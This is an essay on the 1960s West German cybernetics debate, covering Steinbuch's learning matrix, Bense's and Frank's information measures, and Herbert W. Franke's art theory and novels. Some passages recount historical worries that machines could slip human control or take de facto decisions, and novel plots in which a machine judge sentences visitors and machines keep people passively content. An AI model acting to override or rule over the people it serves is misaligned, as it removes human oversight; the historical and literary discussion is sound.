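# Herbert W. Franke and the West German cybernetics debate of the 1960s

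## Cybernetics in West Germany and Steinbuch's Automat und Mensch, 1948 to 1963

Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022) was an Austrian physicist, science writer, computer artist and novelist who worked near Munich. He came from Vienna, where he studied physics and mathematics along with chemistry, psychology and philosophy, and received a doctorate in theoretical physics in 1950 with a dissertation on electron optics. He was a freelance writer from 1957 and published two science fiction novels in 1961. He taught at the University of Munich from 1973 to 1997, at first under the title "cybernetic aesthetics".

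Cybernetics uses one set of concepts to study control and communication in organisms, machines and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book, and in West Germany it became one of the most widely discussed scientific ideas of the 1960s. Karl Steinbuch, a communications engineer in Karlsruhe, applied it to thought. The Stuttgart philosopher Max Bense applied it to art, and Helmar Frank, for a time Steinbuch's assistant, applied it to teaching. Some cyberneticists also hoped to use it to plan society. Franke based a theory of art partly on this work and wrote novels in which machines rule people.

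### Control loops and bits

A control loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. The usual example is a thermostat. Someone sets the dial to 20 °C. If the sensor reads 18 °C, the controller switches the heating on until the room reaches 20 °C. If someone then opens a window, the temperature falls and the cycle starts again. The controller needs no information about windows or weather, because every disturbance appears as a gap between measurement and target. A person has to decide whether 20 °C is a sensible temperature, because the controller cannot judge that.

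The human body holds its temperature near 37 °C in a comparable way, using nerve cells as sensors and sweating and shivering instead of a boiler. Cybernetics started from such similarities. In *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, the historian Philipp Aumann (2007) explains that cyberneticists studied only a system's function and disregarded what it consisted of. They analysed organisms as if they were communications equipment, then tried to build equipment modelled on organisms.

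For communication they had a measure from the American engineer Claude Shannon, who published his theory of information in 1948. It depends only on how improbable a sign is. A sign of probability *p* carries

*I*(*p*) = −log₂ *p* bits.

A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, so the message "heads" carries −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. Two tosses have four possible results, each with probability 1/4 and therefore 2 bits, so the information from independent signs adds up. If a bent coin lands heads with probability 1/8, "heads" carries 3 bits and "tails", with probability 7/8, only about 0.19. The average is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or roughly 0.54 bits per toss, so the receiver learns less from a source whose signs are easy to guess. The meaning of a message does not affect the calculation, so a fair toss carries 1 bit whether it settles who kicks off a football match or who receives an inheritance.

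### Hope and worry

German readers could follow Wiener's programme from early on. Bense published an essay on cybernetics in 1951, and a Frankfurt publisher brought out a translation of one of Wiener's books for general readers in 1952. By 1961 the field had a German journal, *Kybernetik*, and in 1963 a national working group held its first congress, in Karlsruhe. But cybernetics never became a discipline with an agreed subject. Aumann remarks that the institutes with the word in their names had rather little in common.

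Public interest in cybernetics had much to do with factory automation. In *Die Ersetzung des Menschen*, Martina Hessler describes an intense West German debate about automation in the 1950s and 1960s, which originated in the United States. People argued so intensely about the place of human beings alongside technology because engineers could now transfer steering and control to machines, and cybernetics was the science of that transfer.

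Bense's essay already expressed both excitement and unease. He wrote that the decisive technical event of the epoch was the construction of the great mathematical machines, rather than the atomic bomb. People had called them thinking machines, "perhaps with some exaggeration". He argued that their construction had let technology break into social and intellectual life more deeply than before, using the verb *einbrechen*, which can also mean "to burgle".

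Wolfgang Baranowsky quoted this passage about a decade later in *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine (I)*, an article in the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. The article dates from about 1963, since he calls cybernetics "fourteen years young" and dates its start to a book by Wiener that he places in 1949. He first admires factories without workers and computers that finish calculations that would have taken scientists decades. Then he asks whether people could lose control of the robot.

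Wiener took the name of the field from the Greek word *kybernetes*, which Baranowsky translates as "pilot", the local expert who guides a ship into harbour. Unlike a helmsman, who follows orders, a pilot has wide discretion over how to carry out the captain's commission. Baranowsky considers a computer more like the pilot if it chooses its own route to a solution and stores what it finds on the way. Its independence can then only mean independence from its program. As an example, he reports that an electronic brain ran all American air surveillance, checked radar reports of supposed attackers, weighed the risk and in the worst case put the nuclear defences on alert and notified the president. People still made the formal decision about war, but in his view the actual decision had passed to a machine without a conscience.

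Baranowsky also quoted Wiener, who wrote that people want their mechanical slave to be both clever and obedient, but that these demands contradict each other because whoever achieves one completely gives up the other. This worry is stronger than the fear of faulty results because it applies even to a machine that works perfectly. Baranowsky's own answer was calmer. He thought the machine would stay a slave as long as moral conviction governed cleverness, and that robots could seize power only if people lost their sense of good and evil. He did not explain how a society might notice that it was losing that sense.

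### The thesis of *Automat und Mensch*

Steinbuch did more than anyone else to bring these questions to a general audience. He had a doctorate in physics and from 1948 to 1958 directed development at the computer firm Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL) in Stuttgart, where his best-known project automated ordering and dispatch for the mail-order company Quelle. In 1958 he took a chair at the technical university in Karlsruhe. There he spent less and less time on his own research and more on lectures, broadcasts and books, above all the bestseller *Automat und Mensch* ("Automaton and Human Being").

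Steinbuch wrote in *Automat und Mensch* that what we observe of mental functions is the reception, processing, storage and output of information. He thought it neither proven nor likely that explaining them would require assumptions from outside physics, and he expected science to analyse thinking as rationally as it analyses metabolism or muscle movement. His "thesis of cybernetics" holds that "the arrangement and physical interaction of the parts of the organism" can in principle explain life and mental events completely, and that every subjective experience corresponds to a state of the organism that physics can describe. His main evidence was that engineers had built devices to perform functions that, until recently, people had thought only organisms, and human beings in particular, could perform. He believed that building a technical system as large and complex as the human nervous system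 would take effort but was possible in principle.

Steinbuch denied that the brain is a computer. He thought the two differ in substance, structure and essential working properties, and are alike only in producing results that we call mental. He also did not think machines were close to matching the brain. In *Zeichenerkennung*, the chapter on character recognition in the 1961 edition, he retells a story about a famous physicist who would have dismissed any optician for supplying an instrument as poor as the human eye. Steinbuch took the opposite view, that the inferiority of artificial systems to organic ones was most obvious in vision.

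The subtitle of Steinbuch's *Automat und Mensch* changed across its editions. The 1961 subtitle, "on human and machine intelligence", compared the two. The enlarged second edition (1963) offered "cybernetic facts and hypotheses", a more guarded phrase that separated what Steinbuch held to be established from what he was proposing. He kept it for the third edition in 1965. The fourth edition (1971) was subtitled "on the way to a cybernetic anthropology", and its opening chapter had the same title. The comparison of machines with people had become a general theory of what people are. Steinbuch's thesis had already pointed that way, so the subtitles probably reflect growing ambition more than a change of mind. The Viennese computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek, whom Aumann quotes, thought that the response to the book, including the hostile part, had driven Steinbuch into "a mission".

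### The learning matrix

Steinbuch's favourite evidence was a circuit he had designed himself. In a lecture in June 1959, he said that the main difficulty with automata was writing their programs. This had become routine for numerical work, but nobody had even a working hypothesis for programs that could translate between languages or discover new mathematical laws. He wanted automata that would find the necessary steps on their own by changing their behaviour based on experience.

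The learning matrix (*Lernmatrix*) of about 1960 was the first attempt. Steinbuch modeled it on the conditioned reflex, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had studied in dogs. If a signal accompanies food often enough, the dog salivates at the signal alone. Steinbuch's circuit is a grid of wires. Each vertical wire stands for a feature, each horizontal wire stands for a meaning, and the connection at each crossing can change.

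In the learning phase, an operator applies a set of features and the correct meaning at the same time, and the circuit strengthens the connections where an active feature wire crosses the active meaning wire. In the recall phase, which Steinbuch called the *Kannphase* (roughly, "can phase"), the operator applies only the features, and the meaning with the strongest total response is the answer. The circuit also works backwards, from a meaning to its features.

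Take three features of a printed letter, a closed loop, an upright stroke and a dot, and two meanings, "a" and "i". Before learning, every connection is 0. The operator shows an "a", which has a loop and a stroke but no dot, and energises the "a" wire. Then comes an "i", with a stroke and a dot. The grid now holds these values:

| Meaning | Loop | Stroke | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
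| "i" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In recall, each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. These numbers are multiplied by the values in each row and added to give that row's score. A new letter with a loop and a stroke scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for "a" and 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for "i", so the answer is "a". If a smudge hides the stroke of an "i" and leaves only the dot, the scores are 0 for "a" and 1 for "i", and the answer is still correct. If only the stroke is visible, both rows score 1 and the result is a tie. When the matrix is run backwards, the "i" wire returns a stroke and a dot.

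The operator supplied an example of an "a" and its label, and the resulting pattern of connections served as the rule for recognising the letter, so nobody had to write one. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes the same scheme in present-day terms: each meaning is a row of digits with only one digit switched on, so storing one item never disturbs another. The drawback is that similar patterns stored under separate meanings never merge into a common type, so someone has to specify which classes exist.

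Steinbuch saw the matrix as more than a letter reader. It compresses its input, since three yes-or-no features can carry up to 3 bits and a choice between two meanings at most 1. He believed that the human senses do the same with information on its way to consciousness. He also hoped that the matrix would provide a model of how signals acquire meaning, which Shannon's measure leaves out.

A Lernmatrix from 1969 survives at ZKM, an art and media museum in Karlsruhe. According to the museum's catalogue entry, *Lernmatrix*, photocells read five vowels in upper and lower case, and a matrix of two hundred relays learns them and can then recognise letters that do not exactly match the ones it learned.

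The matrix did badly as a product. In August 1960 Steinbuch recommended it to a director of SEL as "a magic wand for learning processes" but admitted in the same letter that he could hardly name a current use for it. A year later he asked the firm to take over the whole project and set up a small laboratory without deadlines. SEL had decided to restrict long-term development of this kind, and in November 1961 it told him that it could no longer promise effective support. The firm continued to help with the legal side, and Steinbuch received a patent in 1965. No other company adopted the matrix. When his institute developed an adaptive controller for industry in 1968 and 1969, its engineers modelled the training process on the matrix but simulated the system as a program on an ordinary digital computer. By about 1970 programs on general-purpose computers had replaced special hardware, and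 Aumann concludes that nobody was still trying to build the matrix for use.

*Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026), which treats the matrix as the earliest associative memory in electronics and computer science, reports, however, that engineers produced several devices and even used them in applications. This is compatible with a commercial failure, because Aumann worked from Steinbuch's correspondence with the firm, where the issue was mass production.

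### Could a machine be intelligent?

Biologists and computer scientists attacked the matrix as a model of the mind. The computer pioneer Friedrich L. Bauer, whom Aumann interviewed in 2006, called it "utter humbug" and crudely mechanistic. The biologist Bernhard Hassenstein granted that Steinbuch had brought a new idea into cybernetics but denied that anyone could model memory or intelligence with it. Aumann shares much of this criticism. Steinbuch had not studied physiology in any depth, and he built into his circuit the mental functions he imagined the brain had. It is circular to conclude from the circuit's success that the brain works the same way. The American critic Mortimer Taube made this charge against cybernetics in general, arguing in a book that appeared in German in 1966 that its practitioners "discovered" what they had already postulated.

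The charge is sound against some uses of the matrix but not others. A machine that reads vowels shows that reading vowels requires nothing beyond physics, but it does not show how a brain reads them. Frank, who worked with Steinbuch from 1961 to 1963, insisted that the two of them wanted to replace people in certain mental tasks by the simplest technical means available, not to copy organisms closely. But he also recommended the matrix as a model for problems in psychology and the humanities, and for that purpose producing similar results is not enough.

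Steinbuch's larger thesis required generalizing from some mental functions to all of them. By the early 1960s engineers had reproduced only a few, so his claim about the others was a forecast. He was still making it in 1971. He admitted then that the field had not met the expectations of the 1950s and that a certain resignation had set in, but he saw no reason to think that researchers would suddenly encounter a function that cybernetics could not explain.

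The most popular objection was the simpler one that a computer only does what its programmers have put into it. Baranowsky replied that human beings don't produce images or ideas "out of themselves" either, without some connection to what they have lived through and learned. Someone who lacks every mathematical concept cannot write a textbook on probability, and even a genius, he argued, only makes unusually good use of small impressions. He thought upbringing and education do for a person roughly what programming does for a machine. But he still considered imagination beyond computers. A computer might find a path to a solution that had not occurred to any scientist, but it would never suddenly think that the second movement of a violin sonata should go a little slower. He offers little argument for this beyond the example, and it fits badly with his own account of genius as the recombination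 of things already learned.

Steinbuch answered the objection as an engineer. In a 1962 essay he compared learning in automata with mutation and selection in nature. In his account, the program varies, the successful variants survive, and the automaton arrives at ways of working "which the designer had not thought of at all". The simple matrix only stores the pairs that an operator presents, but Steinbuch had in mind a more elaborate device, with two or more matrices connected so that they would adapt to their surroundings by themselves. He wrote that they would adapt according to a "given scale of values", which the engineer had to supply.

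## Measuring art and teaching: Bense, Frank and Franke's theory of art, 1957 to 1973

Max Bense hoped to calculate a scale of values for works of art, whereas Steinbuch left the scale of values to the engineer. In 1949 Bense wrote that mathematics was the only way he knew to talk about form in terms that were binding, testable and valid for everyone. Over the next twenty years he developed this idea into the programme of information aesthetics. Walther's *Die Entwicklung der Ästhetik im Werk von Max Bense* traces the programme's growth book by book.

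### Order divided by complexity

Bense started from a formula that the American mathematician George David Birkhoff had proposed in 1933. Birkhoff's "aesthetic measure" is the ratio

*M* = *O* / *C*,

where *O* stands for order and *C* for complexity. A square earns six points for order through its symmetry, balance and upright position. It has four sides, so *M* = 6/4 = 1.5. Ebeling and Schweitzer (2002), in *Zwischen Ordnung und Chaos*, point out that order raises the measure, complexity lowers it, and very different objects can reach the same value. A design with 60 points of order and 40 elements would also score 1.5.

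Bense adopted the formula in 1954. In *Ästhetische Information* (1956), he drew on Shannon and Wiener. He argued that physical processes run towards an even mixture, while an artist forces elements into an uneven and improbable arrangement. He called this order information. The usage follows Wiener but fits badly with Shannon's measure, by which an even mixture of signs carries the most information. Bense's later version of the ratio is closer to Shannon. It replaces Birkhoff's order with redundancy and his complexity with statistical information.

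Redundancy is the predictable share of a message. If *H* is the average information per sign, and *H*max is the average when all signs are equally likely, then

*R* = 1 − *H* / *H*max.

A row of eight squares, each in one of four equally likely colours, carries 16 bits, or 2 bits per square. If red instead has a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4, and yellow and green 1/8 each, a red square carries 1 bit, a blue one 2, and a yellow or green one 3. The average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per square, so a row carries 14 bits on average. The third line of the table shows a source that nearly always produces red.

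| Probabilities of the four colours | Bits per square (*H*) | Bits per row | Redundancy (*R*) | *R* / *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 14 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 0.88 | 3.6 |

Bense did not consider the almost unbroken red the best of the three, although it scores by far the best on this ratio. According to Hönig's *Kunst und Kybernetik* (2008), he thought that a work gains originality as it becomes less predictable, but also needs a recognisable style, because nobody could take in a completely original work. He therefore wanted a balance between surprise and familiarity, but the ratio does not show where that balance lies.

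Bense wanted to replace what he called the "aesthetics of liking" with an aesthetics of findings, in which a critic establishes the properties of a work much as a chemist establishes the composition of a sample. Siegfried Maser, a member of Bense's school who developed the measure further, still considered a "taste vector" indispensable to the analysis. Walther, who is sympathetic to the project, concedes that Bense's 1969 introduction to the subject had still not solved the question of artistic value.

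The other half of the programme was to produce works. Bense used the term "generative aesthetics" for the operations and rules with which someone can deliberately create aesthetic arrangements from a stock of elements. Dreher (2016) describes the usual procedure in *Cybernetics and the Pioneers of Computer Art*. A programmer first limits the possible combinations, for example according to how often one sign follows another in existing texts, and a random generator then chooses among those that remain. Theo Lutz and Rul Gunzenhäuser made computer poems with a random generator. In 1965 Bense exhibited computer drawings by Georg Nees and Frieder Nake in Stuttgart.

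Many artists and critics objected strongly. Walther recalls that traditionalists could not bear even the word "bit" and that artists did not want anyone to calculate them. She suspects that the critics had no alternative to offer. But sceptics have a better reason to object than wounded pride, because the measure in the table ranks monotony first and so cannot replace a critic.

### A viewer with limited capacity

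Birkhoff's ratio describes only the work. Helmar Frank, who had taken his doctorate under Bense, also accounted for the person looking at it. His *Kybernetische Grundlagen der Pädagogik* (1962) was subtitled "an introduction to information psychology", and he published a model of perception the following year.

Smith (2002) summarises its figures in *Lecturer's Précis*. The visual pathway transmits about 10 million bits a second and the auditory pathway about 100,000, but only about 16 bits a second reach consciousness. Short-term memory holds up to about 160 bits, and less than 1 bit a second passes into long-term memory. The East German *Wörterbuch Psychologie* (1976) gives short-term memory an inflow of at most 16 bits a second and a holding time of about 10 seconds, which connects the two best-known figures, since 16 × 10 = 160. It also allows holding times of up to 30 seconds, which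 would give 480 bits, so 160 is better read as a typical value than as a fixed limit.

By Frank's figures, a viewer needs one second to take in the row of eight equally likely colours and, on average, 0.875 seconds when the probabilities are unequal. Short-term memory can hold ten rows of the first kind or eleven of the second. Learning a single 16-bit row by heart takes more than 16 seconds.

Only a viewer who already knows that red is common saves the 2 bits. A newcomer who expects all four colours equally often still has to absorb 2 bits at every square, or 16 for the row. According to Hönig, the French information theorist Abraham Moles argued that because people's expectations depend on their education, an artist can misjudge how much complexity the public will be able to follow.

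Most pictures far exceed these limits. A grid of 20 by 20 squares in four equally likely colours contains 800 bits, which require 50 seconds of uninterrupted attention and are five times the capacity of short-term memory. People cope by combining small signs into larger ones, which the German authors called supersigns. If the same grid consists of 16 blocks, and each block shows one of four patterns that the viewer already knows, the viewer needs to take in only 16 × 2 = 32 bits, which takes two seconds. Anyone measuring the picture therefore has to state which signs a particular person sees in it.

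### Teaching as a control loop

Frank applied this model mainly to teaching. Cybernetic pedagogy treats a lesson as a control loop. Someone sets a goal, such as teaching a pupil to calculate the information in a sign of probability 1/8. A teacher or a machine presents the method and a question, and the pupil's answer serves as the measurement. If the pupil answers "3 bits", the lesson moves on. If the answer is "8", the difference from the target triggers a correction, such as an explanation that 1/8 is half of a half of a half, followed by a question about 1/4.

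In 1962 M. Berger tried out simple teaching programs, including a lesson he wrote to introduce Shannon's measure, on an ER 56, a computer from Steinbuch's former firm SEL. Gunzenhaeuser and Herczeg (2005) record this in a history of teaching computers. They add that Frank and U. Lehnert later worked with the computer firm Nixdorf to develop a small-computer teaching system at the Institute for Cybernetics in Berlin. Learners in the 1960s sat at teleprinters and later at simple screens, where they read texts, typed answers and asked for help. Teachers and trainers still devised the lessons, and the computer stored and presented them and responded to the answers.

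Unlike other kinds of programmed instruction, Frank's approach promised to calculate how much pupils could learn in a given time. If less than 1 bit a second enters long-term memory, 900 bits of new material need more than 15 minutes, and a 45-minute lesson cannot fix more than 2,700 bits. A planner could check on paper whether a syllabus fitted the timetable. However, the figure is only an upper limit and gives no reason to expect that pupils learn more from a machine than from a teacher. Finding that out would require comparing classes.

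The planner also has to know how many bits a lesson contains, which is harder than counting coloured squares. *The Measurement of Verbal Information in Psychology and Education* discusses at length a method derived from a guessing game of Shannon's. A reader guesses a text letter by letter, and the less successful the guesses, the more information the text holds for that reader. The experimenter can repeat the game with someone who has had the lesson. If a passage contains 60 bits for an untaught reader and 40 for a taught one, the lesson has supplied 20. This method accounts for what a reader already knows, but it takes much more work than Frank's constants suggest.

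The control loop has a further weakness. Just as a thermostat regulates only the temperature at its sensor, a teaching program regulates only the answers to its questions, so a pupil who has merely memorised that "1/8" goes with "3" passes the test. Using new numbers in each question makes this less likely, but the program's author still has to foresee pupils' mistakes, and the program has no correction for a mistake nobody foresaw. Calculating information in bits also doesn't show whether pupils should learn about probability or poetry.

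Frank's approach nevertheless became an established part of West German educational research. By 1967 he was a leading figure in the Gesellschaft für Programmierte Instruktion, a society that also welcomed behaviourists and scholars from the humanities. He then headed an Institute for Cybernetic Pedagogy in Paderborn. *Forschung, Entwicklung* (1973), a report by its research centre, the Forschungs- und Entwicklungszentrum für Objektivierte Lehr- und Lernverfahren, gives the institute the tasks of bringing mathematical methods into the science of education and technical methods into educational practice. The results it lists include a multilingual dictionary of the field's terms.

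### From *Kunst und Konstruktion* to *Phänomen Kunst*

Herbert W. Franke came to the subject through photography. In the 1950s he photographed twisted rubber bands, bent wires and the curves that an analog computer drew on an oscillograph, and he wondered why such shapes were attractive. His answer in *Kunst und Konstruktion* (*Art and Construction*, 1957) was that they depict physical quantities related by continuous functions. However far a rubber band is twisted, it passes smoothly from one curve to the next and stays elegant. Franke concluded that artists looking for new abstract pictures should find other physical processes and translate them into visible form.

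In the book, Franke expressed his belief that research could uncover "laws of aesthetics", but he also wrote that the beautiful "is nothing without an authority that evaluates it", and he made his readers the judges. He wanted a "universal drawing machine" to take over routine work, saw no reason in principle why a computer could not apply rules of selection, and asked people not to judge a picture by how it was made.

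None of this required information theory. In *Cybernetic Art Model*, a text from the 1970s, Franke says he had searched works of philosophical aesthetics for a coherent account of how art affects people and found none. He began to examine the question seriously and critically in the 1960s, when he came across the publications of Bense and Moles. So when Franke, a physicist, wrote the 1957 book, he had arrived at similar hopes by a different route, and Bense influenced him only in the following decade.

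In 1966 Franke held a symposium on rational aesthetics at the European Forum in Alpbach, Austria. There he met Georg Färber of the Technical University of Munich, who gave him access to a digital computer with a plotter in 1967. According to Art Meets Science's *Herbert W. Franke's Activites as a publicist between 1968 and 1972*, he used this equipment to make his series *Quadrate* ("Squares").

*Phänomen Kunst* ("The Phenomenon of Art"), published in 1967, offered a scientifically based theory of art centred on perception. Franke argued that works of art give the senses and the brain the best possible conditions for perceiving, and that they satisfy because perception succeeds. In his account, they hold interest through an optimal ratio of information to redundancy. Franke also treated art as a message that passes from artist to public and back. Hönig observes that this feedback matters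 only where Franke discusses the history, social role and economics of art.

The version from the 1970s puts the optimum at about 16 bits a second entering consciousness. At that rate, people are interested and want the situation to continue. When less information arrives, they are bored and look for a more productive source. When more arrives, they are irritated and either concentrate harder or give up. A work of art is a stream of information that someone has designed to meet the optimum. A screen that showed a new row of eight equally likely colours every second would hold a viewer's interest. At one row every four seconds, the rate would fall to 4 bits a second and the viewer would be bored, and at four rows a second it would rise to 64.

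This corrects the fault in Bense's ratio, which always rises with more order. Franke's measure is best at a middle value, so the nearly uniform red row fails because it is dull. The measure also reconciles the two convictions of 1957, since the limits of perception apply to everyone while the amount of information in a work depends on what each viewer knows. According to Art Meets Science, the foundation that looks after Franke's work, Bense was looking for an absolute work of art, while Franke connected information with psychology and let the viewer decide what counts as art. This gives Franke a little too much credit, because Frank had made the connection with psychology by 1963.

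Franke's figures of 16 and 160 bits match Frank's. Franke attributes them to "psychological testing" and does not name Frank, so the borrowing is an inference, though a strong one because the numbers are so specific. There is direct evidence that he read Frank in *About Myself* (Franke, 1978), where he calls himself "a scientist and cybernetician" and quotes Frank's book on cybernetics and philosophy for the rule that a rough model is acceptable as long as one can refine it step by step. He uses the rule to defend simplification in popular science, and the quotation does not concern art. Franke himself said that Bense's and Moles's publications prompted his work. The foundation also counts Steinbuch's cybernetic approach among his starting points, but does not name a particular text or meeting.

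Franke promoted computer art as well as making it. His exhibition *Wege zur Computerkunst* ("Ways to Computer Art") opened in Berlin in 1968 and, in various versions, had travelled to around 150 cities by 1986. It included concrete painting and photography, because he cared more about a rational method of composition than about the machine that carried it out. His book *Computergraphik – Computerkunst* followed in 1971. In its notice of the 2026 edition of *Computergrafik*, Franke's publisher calls the 1971 book the first compendium of the new art form. He began teaching cybernetic aesthetics in Munich in 1973.

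### What counting signs leaves out

The main objection to all these measures is that, like Shannon's theory, they disregard meaning. Werner (2018), in *Kybernetische[s] Zeich[n]en*, quotes a 1967 passage in which Bense's student Felix von Cube conceded this. Von Cube added that anyone who wants to say something about content must first work out how it corresponds to the structures the theory can measure.

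In *Besprechungen*, a Jesuit named Schade reviewed a 1968 volume of lectures to art teachers on art and cybernetics. He granted that computers could measure the effect of elementary forms, assist critics and even produce a kind of artificial art. But he held that breaking a work into measurable elements would never capture Chartres Cathedral or Chagall's painting of the fall of an angel. He saw both works as analogies of life and death, belonging to a realm of qualities that nobody can reduce to quantities. He also cited Frank to support his claim that an automaton can neither create nor interpret such works, because it has no consciousness.

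Bense answered part of this by distinguishing semantic information, which survives a paraphrase, from aesthetic information, which exists only in one particular realisation. A paraphrase of a poem can keep its plot, for example, but not its aesthetic information. In 1962 he added that aesthetic information always carries some semantic information, and he turned increasingly to the American philosopher Charles Peirce's theory of signs. These distinctions give a critic better terms for describing what Chartres means, but Bense did not include them in his calculation. The ratio in his 1969 book still consisted of redundancy and statistical information.

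Franke first replied by limiting the claim. He began with abstract art, which depicts nothing, so a researcher can concentrate on a picture's structure. In his series *DRAKULA* he used dragon curves, lines that turn left or right at regular intervals. Each turn is a choice between two possibilities, so he counted it as one bit. He proposed to test his theory with pictures of this kind.

Even here, the number of bits depends on how the curve is described. The standard dragon curve is made by folding a strip of paper in half repeatedly in the same direction and then opening every fold to a right angle. Ten folds give 1,023 turns, or 1,023 bits by Franke's method, which would occupy a viewer for 64 seconds. Someone who knows the rule can specify the whole curve with the words "fold ten times". Franke himself defines complexity by the shortest possible coding, and by that definition the curve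 contains far fewer than 1,023 bits. The experiment would still be worth doing, but whoever ran it would have to establish what the viewers know.

The right rate of information may be necessary for a work to please, but it cannot be enough. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin every second supply exactly 16 bits a second, and hardly anyone would enjoy listening to them. Hönig names a related problem, the emotional value of a work, which depends on the individual viewer and which neither Bense nor Franke managed to include.

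Franke's fuller reply to the objection about meaning was a model with several levels. People can focus on different levels of the same work, and if each level suits their capacity, they find something new whenever they return to it. A visitor to Chartres might look first at the pattern of a window, then at its figures, and on a later visit follow the story they tell. This explains how a work can stay interesting after the first impression, which the rate of 16 bits a second does not. But counting information requires a list of possible signs and their probabilities. Such a list exists for coloured squares, but nobody has drawn one up for the meaning of a biblical story. Franke also used the model for his fiction, with an exciting plot on one level, the setting on another, and the workings of a society beneath them.

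## Franke's novels and his book on manipulation, 1960 to 1965

Herbert W. Franke's early novels appeared with the Munich publisher Goldmann, where he also worked as an editor. Hans Esselborn, a literary scholar from Cologne who co-edits the collected edition of Franke's fiction, explains in *Literary Pioneer Herbert W. Franke* that Goldmann's series introduced West German readers to science fiction of the Anglo-American kind. Until then, many German novels about the future had followed Hans Dominik's pattern. In his part of *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (1984), by Lang, Schröder and Franke, Franke complained that little happens in Dominik's plots except that a brilliant engineer overcomes obstacles. In newer science fiction, he wrote, events happen to the main character, who knows no more about them than the reader.

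Franke became an author in the series by chance, when a volume was missing and he filled the gap with his own stories. Goldmann published the 65 stories, most of them very short, in 1960 as *Der grüne Komet* ("The Green Comet"). Esselborn tells this story in an obituary in *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023*, edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2023), but says that another Munich publisher, Kindler, commissioned the series. This is probably a slip, because Goldmann published both the stories and the novels that followed. Franke was still involved in 1965, according to the catalogue of the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, which links him to volume 55 of Goldmann's space paperbacks, a novel by the American Algis Budrys. The books were cheap and had large print runs. Franke's *Der Elfenbeinturm* (1965), for example, cost 2.40 marks in paperback, and Goldmann printed 20,000 copies.

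Franke later described science fiction as thinking in models, in which an author chooses a tense starting situation, fixes the rules and works out the consequences until they end in catastrophe or bliss. The rules need not match those of our world, but the author may not break them halfway through. Like a scientist setting up an experiment, the author leaves out whatever does not affect the result. Franke called this a literary thought experiment "following the strict rules of cybernetic model tests". In a 1972 essay he had already described fiction as a way of trying out the consequences of technical measures, but both statements are later than the novels of 1961 to 1965.

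Anyone who quotes these novels also needs to check the edition. SF Encyclopedia's *Franke, Herbert W* lists revised versions of *Die Glasfalle* (1981), *Das Gedankennetz* (1982) and *Der Orchideenkäfig* (1982). It lists none for *Der Elfenbeinturm*, although the novelist Dietmar Dath, writing in the 2023 yearbook, calls the 1965 text a "first version". Small computers were on sale by 1982, so a sentence that seems far-sighted for 1961 may come from a revision made twenty years later. The first English translations, *The Orchid Cage* (1973) and *The Mind Net* (1974), came out before the revisions, so the revised texts can be compared with them.

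### Tests and drugs

In *Das Gedankennetz* ("The Thought Net", 1961), the state wants to know how its citizens would behave if they had the chance to disobey. Campoamor Stursberg retells the plot in *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*. The novel opens with episodes that seem unconnected. Explorers find preserved brains on a dead planet and revive them with a computer, and the awakened mind takes control. Two other explorers study branching structures that float on a whitish ocean, and a deposed dictator tries to flee his planet. About halfway through, the reader learns that a panel of lawyers and psychiatrists is examining a man called Eric Frost. They have connected him to the thought net, which creates artificial experiences in his brain, and are analysing his reactions.

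The test and the surgery form a control loop for loyalty. The state sets the target behaviour, the test measures Frost's reactions, and surgery is meant to remove the difference. Frost fails the test and escapes with a clinic assistant into the sewers, where the state has no power and outcasts live by violence. But the escape is also a simulation, which the examiners use to test the assistant. At the end, the brains from the first episode turn out to be Frost's and hers.

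A test like this works only if people do not recognise it, because anyone who did could pretend to be a loyal citizen. The examiners therefore have to make the simulation indistinguishable from life. Once they succeed, nobody can be sure that any experience is real, even a successful escape. The publisher of the current e-book of Franke's *Das Gedankennetz* describes the plot as a desperate fight against the "psychotechnical interventions" of a state that levels everything.

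The ruler in *Die Glasfalle* ("The Glass Trap", 1962) uses simpler means of control. The soldier Phil Abersen spends his days on pointless manoeuvres under the influence of drugs. He tries to stop taking them and plans to kill his commander. He gradually discovers that there is no enemy. He and his comrades survived a nuclear catastrophe and fled into space to look for a new planet. The commander, who is also their doctor, drugs them so that they believe they are soldiers holding back an attack. According to Esselborn, the drugs also hide a shortage of supplies.

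When Abersen finally faces the commander, he cannot kill him because he is convinced that life without a leader is impossible. He returns to the drugs. The commander's power thus rests partly on this belief, which Abersen still holds after seeing through the deception. But Abersen's resistance has spread doubts, and documents at the end of the novel describe how the colony later found new ways to develop.

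### The machines of the orchid cage

In *Der Orchideenkäfig* ("The Orchid Cage", 1961), which has no dictator, two teams from a far-future Earth where exploration has become a sport compete to find out who once lived on an abandoned planet. The players stay at home, connected to a computer, and act through artificial bodies on the planet. Each of the novel's three parts ends with the destruction of these bodies, according to Unapologetic Reviews' *The Orchid Cage by Herbert W. Franke* (2025), a reader's account. The teams pass through a ring of advanced technology into a half-ruined medieval town, which turns out to be a projection hiding an enormous control centre.

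Their intrusion sets the factories working again. Art Meets Science's *“The Orchid Cage” at Springer* describes the climax in connection with a stage version of the novel. A local judge called the Machine holds the visitors responsible for the damage and sentences them to death, which hardly troubles them because the Machine can reach only their duplicates. The Machine then reveals what has become of the inhabitants.

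In Franke's *Der Orchideenkäfig*, the inhabitants are still in the city, and machines look after them. A visitor asks what certain threads are for and learns that they supply "pleasant ideas: rest, contentment, happiness". When the visitor asks whether the inhabitants think, the reply is "Why should they think?", since happiness comes only through feeling and everything else gets in the way. The publisher prints this dialogue in its description of the current e-book but does not state whether the wording dates from 1961 or 1982.

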